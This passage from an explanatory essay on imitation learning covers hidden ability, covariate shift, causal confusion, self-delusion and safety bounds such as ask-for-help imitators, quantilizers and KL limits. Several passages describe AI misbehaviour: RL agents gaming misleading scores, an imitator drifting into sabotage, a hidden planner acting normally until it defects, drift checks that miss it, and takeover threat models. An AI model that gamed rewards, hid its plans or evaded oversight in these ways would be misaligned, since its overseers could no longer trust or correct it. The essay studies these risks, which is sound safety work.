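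Such a model also keeps what it has learnt from strong people when it is set to copy a weak one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, a single network that predicts human chess moves at 11 skill levels. They selected positions in which it blundered at the lowest level but found the best move at the highest. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the skill level.

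Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which contains 8.2% of its parameters. At the lowest skill levels, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. They used moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, so the retraining brought out ability that the network had learnt from stronger players, not ability beyond theirs. The result still shows that weak play is poor evidence of weak ability. If a developer relied on a model staying weak because it imitated novices, a small amount of further training could remove that protection.

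It is harder for a model to combine two people's knowledge into an answer that neither could give. If one expert knows who invented a machine and another knows where that person was born, the model has to combine both facts to say where the machine's inventor was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on separate facts like these, along with 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert could make. It learnt the separate facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%.

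The score rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. This turned one hard question into two easier ones, each of which a single expert could answer. The model was still trained by imitation, but its final answer no longer copied anyone's. Even so, a person who had read both experts could have worked it out. Abreu and colleagues say their account leaves out "skill discovery", which is closer to the kind of progress Byrnes thinks imitation cannot supply.

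### Searching over an imitator's suggestions

Chess models that only imitate people still miss tactics that a program would find by looking ahead. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained one on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. Of the public models Badanin tested, it beat every other one trained without search, rewards or preference tuning. Even so, Badanin considers programs that combine position evaluation with deep search far stronger than any model without search.

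In this kind of program, an imitator can suggest moves, and a second predictor, which can also learn from human games, estimates who will win from a given position. The program tries a suggested move, the likely replies and its own next moves, and favours moves that lead to good positions. Unlike voting, it could reject the mistake that 60% of players make in the trap described earlier, if the damage became clear a few moves later. The imitator still strongly influences the choice, because the program spends little time on moves to which the imitator gives a very low probability. If the second predictor learnt from human games, it may also reproduce people's misjudgements about who is winning.

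In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested Allie, a model that learnt from 91 million human games. Versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 fast games against people on Lichess. When Allie sampled its moves and tried to match its opponent's level, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, close to their level, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500. A version set to a rating of 2500 that always played its most likely move performed at 2260 against these stronger players.

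With search, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 against the same class of players. It tried an average of only 50 continuations per position, and more when it predicted that a person would think longer. So Allie without search had fallen well short of the strongest players it imitated. Those players look ahead before they move, and a network without search has to make up for that with a fixed amount of computation.

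Adding a little search did not make Allie's play less humanlike. Its top move matched the human player's 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% without search, and the improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found a similar result in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They used KL divergence to penalise the search for moving away from an imitator's choices. The resulting programs were stronger than the imitators and predicted human moves better.

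Limited search can improve an imitator of experts, because experts search too. With more search, the program increasingly chooses moves for their consequences, whether or not a person would play them, and it stops being an imitator. A penalty can slow this change, but only to a limited extent.

In the mid-2010s, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo, a Go program built by training a network to predict expert players' moves and then improving it with RL. A second network learnt to predict the winner of games that the program played against itself. According to *Mastering the game of Go*, the networks without search played about as well as the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0. RL had already shaped both networks, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding search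 to an imitator.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Search changes which move a program selects during a game, whereas RL changes the network itself, so that the network can rank highest a move that no person would consider. This makes RL the most effective way to exceed the demonstrators' ability, and also the clearest departure from imitation.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes a method halfway between imitating people and pursuing a reward. It ranks human demonstrations automatically and infers a reward that explains the ranking. A system trained on this reward can do more of whatever made the better demonstrations better, and so outperform the best of them. Although the method is called imitation learning, the system is pursuing a reward and may find ways to earn it that no demonstrator used.

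AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's next version, used no human games. It played against itself, and its network learnt to predict the moves its search selected and the winner of each game. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the researchers' finding that the self-taught player beat a human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

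AlphaGo Zero's network was still learning to predict recorded moves, which looks a lot like behavioural cloning. But its demonstrator was a program that kept improving, so the network wasn't limited to human level. Imitating a fixed program can have a similar result. Badanin mentions a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 without using search during play, almost 400 points above the level people usually associate with grandmasters. The argument that imitation stops at human level therefore depends on who the demonstrators are. It doesn't apply to a language model trained to copy the outputs of a stronger model, unless the stronger model is itself limited to human ability.

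### What a new theorem would show

Like AlphaGo, the leading language models combine imitation with RL, and they can make many attempts at a hard problem. If one of them proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, the proof would be little evidence of what imitation alone could have done.

Testing the base model without RL would help, but the test would also have to avoid adding search. Byrnes guesses that a base model might produce a certain difficult proof in 0.1% of attempts, and a model trained with RL on checkable problems in 30%. If a computer can check the proofs and the attempts are independent, the base model has about a 63% chance of producing a correct proof in 1,000 attempts, and the RL-trained model has about a 66% chance in three. The base model has had no RL, but the checker discards the failed attempts that a faithful imitator would also produce. Combining repeated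 attempts with a checker is a simple form of search, and its success depends on proofs being easy to check.

A fairer test would give a base model one attempt at each of many problems that people had tried and failed to solve, with no solutions or close variants in its training data. If it solved a good number of them, that would be strong evidence that imitation can surpass all the people being imitated. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack the ability, or it might have the ability and still write what a typical mathematician would, as Maia-2 plays a novice's moves in positions where it can find better ones.

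## What goes wrong when an imitator acts on its own

A chess model that predicts a single move starts from a position that people reached, but an imitator carrying out a long task soon has to act in situations that its own earlier actions created. This change in situations is called covariate shift, and it is why NVIDIA's team could not train its car on human driving alone.

### How one error leads to the next

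Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far left and ends up 30 centimetres from the middle of the lane. The human drivers rarely strayed that far, so few of the training images look like the camera's current view. The network is less reliable on unfamiliar images, so it is more likely to make another error, and even a small one may take the car further from anything the drivers did.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the imitator errs in a situation the demonstrator reached. If *J* is the expected total cost, π the imitator's policy and π* the demonstrator's, then

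$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because an imitator has *T* chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to *T* steps.

If an imitator has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task, it will take one bad step on average if it recovers from each error immediately, but about 37 if it never recovers from its first error. With a 0.1% chance of error and no recovery, the average is about 4.9 bad steps in 100 and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. Testing a driving imitator on recorded human driving would not show whether it can recover, because every test image comes from a situation in which the human was still in control.

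### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

The obvious remedy is to show the imitator how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it act and record the situations it gets into, and the demonstrator labels each one with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new imitator and repeat.

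With enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly *uT*ε instead of *T*²ε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the imitators reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can always get back to the middle of the lane within five steps, *u* is about 5, and the bound for the 100-step task falls from 100 to about 5. If a single error can send the car over a cliff, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound does not improve.

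Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each lap supplied about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With a rival method, which gradually replaced the person's control with the imitator's, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

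But the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. An imitator learning to drive a real car has to make its mistakes on the road, and the human driver correcting it has to say how they would have steered without feeling how the car responds. Cohen and colleagues look for guarantees in environments that never reset, where an imitator might not be able to start again after a crash.

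### When plain cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that compounding errors are often a smaller problem than the quadratic bound suggests, because the bound uses an average error rate, which leaves out how errors are spread across runs. For years researchers had taken the bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger.

If an imitator cannot recover from an error, how well it does on its own depends on the chance that a run contains any error. Suppose two imitators both err on 1% of the steps in 100-step recordings. The first makes its errors independently, so about 63% of the recordings contain at least one. The second gets 99% of the recordings completely right and every step of the remaining 1% wrong. When they act on their own and cannot recover, the first takes about 37 bad steps per run on average and the second takes one.

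Log loss controls that chance, because adding up the loss over every step of a demonstration gives the log loss for the whole run. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator's set of possible policies, Π, includes the demonstrator's. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and *R*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by no more than

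$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, not its square. Asking the demonstrator for help cannot improve on this in general.

The experimental results mostly agreed. One imitator copied a simulated walking figure and another copied a player of the Atari game Beamrider, and each did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. However, the demonstrators were neural networks, and each imitator had the same design as its demonstrator, so an exact copy was always possible.

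People fit these assumptions less well. They act differently in similar situations, and the number of demonstrations needed to imitate such a demonstrator can grow with the square of the task's length, even with interactive help. A network may also be unable to represent a person's policy exactly, and the error this adds can again depend on the task's length. Interactive help is also valuable when an action is hard to copy but its errors are easy to correct. For example, a robot that can't learn a person's delicate way of picking up a cup could still learn to straighten the cup afterwards.

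### Actions that are never exactly right

The favourable result depends on the imitator being able to choose exactly the demonstrator's action. It can do this with a chess move or a word, but a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some tasks these small errors grow exponentially. If each step multiplies an error by 1.1, a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

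An imitator can amplify its own errors even when the machine it controls is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away if nobody does anything. A proof of this uses two machines, each with a demonstrator who controls it well. The imitator can't tell from the recordings which machine it has, and corrections that steady one make the other unstable. An imitator that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would not be imitating the demonstrator. If it copies the demonstrator's corrections, it will amplify its own errors on one of the machines.

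In a simulation of one such machine, sending random commands, or none, caused larger errors at first but did better in the end than any of the trained imitators. Plain cloning did badly, while diffusion policies, which can represent several very different actions for the same situation, did better. They improved further when they committed to four or eight actions at a time, perhaps because an imitator that can't react to each small error as it appears amplifies fewer of them.

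The theorem covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, apart from random noise that does not depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning can work well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. NVIDIA widened that range artificially by shifting and rotating images. But if the machine itself is unstable, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

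### Learning the wrong cue

An imitator can also fail because it has learnt the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so an imitator that learns to brake when the light is on will score well on them. On the road, however, that imitator never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked. An imitator trained with the dashboard covered would drive better.

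Causal confusion occurs when an imitator learns a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of the cue that causes it. For example, it may learn to brake when it sees a light that comes on because the driver is braking. Training on more recordings of the same kind would not help, and testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light would predict braking in those too.

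Information about the recent past can have the same effect as the light. Suppose a driver brakes ten times in 1,000 frames, for several frames each time. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, so it is right 98% of the time, but it would never start to brake when driving by itself.

de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with cloned drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A version that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had an average of 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Their own tests, in which they added the previous action to what the imitator could see, support the explanation more directly. In the Atari game Pong, for instance,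 the extra information improved predictions of the demonstrator's moves and lowered the imitator's score in play.

To fix this, they first train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, so that it contains one policy that uses the brake light, another that ignores it, and so on. They then test which subset is right by running the policies and comparing their scores, or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies disagree.

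On two simple control tasks, comparing scores recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. Asking the demonstrator took fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds to do as well on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On Atari games, comparing scores worked well, but asking the demonstrator did not. Comparing scores is partly a search for reward, though, and not pure imitation. Both versions depend on first separating an image into distinct factors, such as the position of the ball and the state of the light. de Haan and colleagues had tested the method only on artificial versions of the problem.

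More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where demonstrators looked during a task as evidence of what caused their actions. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has probably looked at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard light. This seems promising for driving, but it would help less when people act on something they remember.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

An imitator can go wrong even if it has learnt the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of many games, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

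The model works perfectly as a predictor. It assigns each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has chosen box 1, it correctly predicts that the prize is there. When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, whichever one it picked, because nobody in the records ever opened the wrong box.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model should treat an expert's choice as evidence about the boxes, but its own choice tells it nothing about them. Statisticians write "do" for an action that someone imposes from outside:

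$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An imitator's error could spread if it treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose doctors prescribe antibiotics only after a test has shown a bacterial infection, and 30% of patients have such an infection. An imitator that can't see the test results prescribes antibiotics to 30% of patients, more or less at random. If it then takes each prescription as proof of a positive test, it will tell the patient that the infection is bacterial without checking.

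The solution is for the model to update its beliefs only on the effects of its actions, not on the fact that it chose them. In the game, it would guess where the prize is, open that box, and learn from what it finds. Under broad conditions, this model will eventually behave like the expert. But teaching it to do this requires knowing what the demonstrators knew when they acted, which the records may not show. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the model sees everything relevant that the demonstrator saw, and shrinks if its observations are rich enough to reveal the situation.

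*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes both causal confusion and self-delusion to hidden common causes. In the driving example, a hazard on the road causes the driver to brake and the brake light to come on. In the box game, the position of the prize determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside it. Ortega and colleagues instead treat self-delusion as a separate problem from hidden causes that distort the recorded data. The distinction matters to a developer because hiding the brake light during training fixes the driving imitator, whereas the predictions of the model in the box game are already correct.

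### What carries over to language models

During ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the preceding words of text that people wrote. When it writes, it predicts from its own earlier words, so it faces covariate shift too. Ross and colleagues describe a 2006 result about a predictor that was likewise always given the correct previous output during training. In the worst case, a predictor with a 1% error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own outputs.

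Language models have some advantages over cloned drivers. Their outputs are discrete words, so the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply directly. They also train with log loss and use the same parameters at every step, and in theory both of these help plain cloning. But human writing varies enormously, and nobody knows whether a transformer can represent the process that produced it.

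*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* includes a language experiment in which one network learns to close three kinds of bracket in the right order and another learns to imitate it. The imitator did worse on longer sequences, probably because they required a more complicated demonstrator, not because errors were compounding. The task is also much simpler than writing a report.

The finished text in a model's training data may have the same weakness as the kart laps. Writers usually delete their false starts, so the data contain many correct arguments and fewer examples of someone noticing and fixing a mistake partway through. Developers could collect more of those examples or, as in DAgger, ask people to correct the model's own drafts.

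Recovery matters even more when a model works as an agent, running commands and changing files over hundreds of steps. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that will ruin the task unless it is repaired. An agent that repairs no errors will finish about 13% of the time, while one that notices and repairs nine in ten will finish about 82% of the time.

Today's agents have also been trained with RL, which lets a model practise in situations that its own actions produced. An agent may have learnt to recover from its errors during RL, so its record on long tasks does not show how well imitation alone would do. A fair test would train a model only to imitate people's work on computers, then measure how its results change as tasks get longer.

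Self-delusion could affect a language model even in a short task. People who cite a paper have usually seen it, so a model that imitates them may treat a citation it invented as evidence that the paper exists, and go on to summarise its findings. Giving the model access to a library would help, because it could then check the citation against something it hadn't written.

### Clumsy failures and competent ones

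An imitator that has drifted usually gets worse at its task. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of skilful actions in situations that no demonstrator had been in, where a drifting imitator is least reliable. Covariate shift therefore weakens Cohen and Hutter's premise that advanced imitators imitate well, but does little to weaken their conclusion about extinction. A drifting imitator's clumsy failures can still kill people if it is driving a lorry or setting a drug dose.

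More worryingly, an error could lead the imitator into a different kind of human behaviour, which it can copy well. Suppose 90% of the programmers in a model's data are careful and make a mistake in one line in 1,000, and the other 10% are careless and make one in 20. The model makes a mistake while imitating a careful programmer because it lacks skill. Based on the text so far, the probability that the writer is careless is now about 85%. If the model continues accordingly, its expected rate of mistakes rises from about 0.6% to 4.3% per line.

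The model has seen situations like this in its training data, and it is now accurately imitating a bad programmer. In the same way, it could go from an accidental insult to a hostile conversation, or from a careless deletion to sabotage. This would still be human behaviour, but it could be skilful, harmful and look deliberate. A perfect imitator would behave like this only as often as such people appear in its data, but an imperfect one also makes errors of its own.

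Operators can look for drift by checking whether the imitator is facing situations unlike those in its training data, and if it is, they can hand control back to a person. This check would miss an imitator that has learned to write careless code, because the training data are full of careless code. It might also miss a hidden planner like the one Hubinger and colleagues describe, which would act normally until it had a reason to stop.

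## What can be proved about an imitator's behaviour

Checks on a running system can miss the worst failures, so some researchers have tried to prove limits on an imitator's behaviour in advance. The most useful result for safety would be a proof that the imitator will almost never cause a disaster that the demonstrator would almost never cause. An imitator can be very accurate on average and still fail to meet this standard.

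### Additive and multiplicative bounds

An additive bound limits how much the imitator's chance of causing any event can exceed the demonstrator's to a fixed amount, such as one percentage point. If human drivers arrive late on 20% of trips, the imitator will be late on at most 21%, which is close enough. But if a human driver causes some disaster once in a billion trips, the bound allows the imitator to cause it on just over 1% of trips, or about ten million times as often.

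A multiplicative bound limits the ratio of the two probabilities. If the imitator is at most ten times as likely as the demonstrator to cause any event, it will cause the disaster at most once in 100 million trips. It will also never do anything that the demonstrator has no chance of doing.

The results on how errors grow in behavioural cloning are additive, because they add a term to the demonstrator's average cost. Ordinary training doesn't supply a multiplicative bound either, because log loss only weakly penalises a small probability on something the demonstrator never does. A probability of 5% costs only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is the natural one.)

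More records rule out rare actions only slowly. If an action is missing from 100,000 independent records of the same situation, we can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 100,000. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take about three billion records. A proof about rare disasters therefore needs a further assumption about the demonstrator, or a way for the imitator to get help.

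### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues use both. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight based on how plausible it is before any data arrive. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator increases the weight of the models that predicted the action well. It then keeps a set of top models. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

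For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any top model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose. For example, suppose three driving models are still in the set:

| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model C | 70% | 30% | 0% |
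| Imitator acts by itself | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help the other 20% of the time. It never turns right on its own, because under one plausible model the demonstrator wouldn't.

If the true model is in the set, the imitator can't choose any action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, because the minimum can't be higher than the true probability. Asking for help can make an action slightly more likely, because the demonstrator may then choose it. If model A is true, the car goes straight 20% of the time by the imitator's choice and another 4% by the demonstrator's, or 24% in total. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a long run, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the imitator stops asking.

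Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on this. If |A| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior weight of the true model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Because the sum of the cubes is finite, requests must become rarer, though they may never stop. A system that made a request with probability 1/√*t* at step *t* would satisfy a limit of this kind and make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

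The true model stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. Suppose that the demonstrator would cause some bad event within *t* steps with probability *p*. The probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

Unlike an additive bound, this bound approaches zero as *p* does, but it does so extremely slowly. With two possible actions, a prior weight of 10% on the true model, an α of 0.001 and a run of only 100 steps, the bound is below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is less than about one in 10<sup>74,000</sup>. No one could establish that a person's chance of doing something was that low. The theorem shows that this kind of guarantee is possible in principle, but the bound is too weak to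 certify a real system.

The imitator may do much better than the formula. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for three fussy clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator began with about half a million models of her choices, and α was 10<sup>−14</sup>. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. It was also very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the best-supported model gave one combination of features a 22% probability for one client, but the imitator used 11% because one of the far less likely models still in the set gave that figure.

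### What the guarantee assumes

The programmers built the simulated employee so that she was certain to be among the half-million models. The theorems assume that a real demonstrator is among the models too. If not, the top models might all predict the same action, one the person would never take, and the imitator would take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues admit that the assumption is often unrealistic. They hope that a close approximation of the demonstrator would be good enough, but haven't proved this.

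The designer also has to set α well below the true model's prior weight without knowing that weight. Making α smaller reduces the chance of losing the true model but allows many more requests for help. If α shrinks in proportion to the prior weight *w*, halving *w* makes the limit on requests about 16 times as large. Starting with a long period of pure demonstration can help by ruling out many of the wrong models.

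The results about events also require the world to respond the same way whether the person or the machine acted. A client who gets annoyed on learning that a machine wrote an email would break this condition, even if the employee would have written the same words.

The imitator is computable in theory, but it would also need too much computation for anyone to run. To make it likely that the true model is on the list, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that computes a policy within a certain time limit. That list is infinite, and the number of programs of a given length doubles with each extra bit.

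*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that doesn't have to weigh a list of programs. At each step the learner has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of these chances. This is a demanding standard, since a system that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The learner never sees these probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

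Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's dose for a 70-kilogram patient is about right for someone who weighs 71. They prove that even under this assumption, in the worst case, a learner either constantly asks the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

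The result is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor then fall towards zero as the run gets longer. For example, a mentor might act whenever a reading passes a fixed cut-off. This class is learnable if the readings are random enough, but an opponent who could choose each reading exactly could keep forcing mistakes. This approach avoids the enormous list of programs but still assumes that the designer knows what kind of policy the mentor follows.

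A guarantee can also come from a model of the physical world. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, have a driving imitator propose an action, which they then map to one that a separate calculation has found safe. An action counts as safe if some later manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would avoid a collision whatever the other drivers did. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators drove dangerously. But the designers need to know how cars move and to define a collision, and there is no comparable definition of harm for a general assistant.

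### Quantilizers

People often want a system to do better than its demonstrators, which means using some measure of success to choose among actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, a way to do this while keeping a multiplicative bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected success. A quantilizer then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities.

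With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth. If *D(a)* is the base probability of an action and *Q(a)* the quantilizer's, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

So the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most one in 100,000, even if the measure of success ranks the disaster first. In that case, a system that maximised the measure would cause the disaster every time. Taylor also proved that if a designer knows only the average hidden harm under the base distribution, no other way of choosing gives a better guarantee.

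A simple way to get the same kind of bound is to draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the highest-scoring one. The chance that the ten include a disastrous action is at most ten times the chance that a single draw is disastrous. However, both methods inherit the base distribution's faults. If the imitator assigns 1% probability to an action its demonstrator would never take, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could take it 10% of the time.

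The bound also gets worse over a series of decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes six choices in a row, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans once avoids this, but then a plan that people would produce only once in a billion attempts is hard to find without also allowing risks to grow by a factor of a billion.

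In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a pinball player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop. RL agents exploited the misleading scores in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and on the third task, driving a car up a hill.

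Taylor's guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, pinball. Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the score can omit unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, because a high-scoring action might sacrifice something valuable that the demonstrators provided without being told to. Only plain imitation keeps a guarantee in that case.

### Why a KL limit can fail to restrain RL

The KL penalty that developers use to restrain RL rules out actions to which the base policy gives no probability at all, but it restrains merely unlikely ones much less than one might expect. Suppose the base policy would cause some event once in a million runs, and the RL policy has a total budget of 1 nat. It can raise the event's probability to about 9.5%:

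$$0.095\,\log\frac{0.095}{0.000001} + 0.905\,\log\frac{0.905}{0.999999} \approx 1.09 - 0.09 = 1.00$$

The table shows how likely an event can become under three limits. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for any single event, so limiting it gives an additive bound.

| Limit | Event with base probability 0 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
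| Total variation distance of 1% | 1% | About 1% | About 1% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat, RL policy first | 0 | About 9.5% | About 5.9% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The KL limit is loose because it applies to an average over everything the policy does. A quantilizer that picks from the best 37% of its base policy's actions also diverges from that policy by about 1 nat, but it limits the increase in each action's probability separately, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event only to 2.7 in a million.

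The calculation so far applies to a base policy that behaves exactly like the people it was trained on. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that the problem is worse when the base policy only approximates them. If the base policy gives a small probability to something people never do, an RL policy can stay very close to the base policy while its divergence from the people is infinite.

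The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that weights programs by the Solomonoff prior, which favours shorter ones. One program acts as a person would, and another does the same until the first message of 2030, then tries to get as much reward as possible. As long as the data contains nothing from 2030, both programs fit it equally well, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the second program needs 30 extra bits of instructions, it has about a billionth of the first one's weight.

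An imitator that just sampled its actions would follow the second program about once in a billion runs. An RL agent can search for that possibility and make it certain. Its KL divergence from the imitator would then be at most about 21 nats over its entire lifetime, however many actions it takes after the switch. In their defence of imitators, Cohen and Hutter had dismissed as cumbersome explanations that make an exception for special situations. That argument is good for an imitator acting alone, but it doesn't help once RL is searching for the exceptions.

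The cost doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has learnt from. More data can only reduce the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

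Current systems are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An RL agent played a teacher, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student and served as the agent's base policy. The agent earned reward when another model judged the student's replies positive in tone. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, which is stricter than the usual per-token penalty.

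With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learnt to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half marks. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did this less thoroughly. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

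With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

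The experiment supports the claim that RL can make an imitator behave in simple ways that people don't. It doesn't show that RL can also make it behave dangerously, and the agent was far too weak to make the kind of plan the theorem describes.

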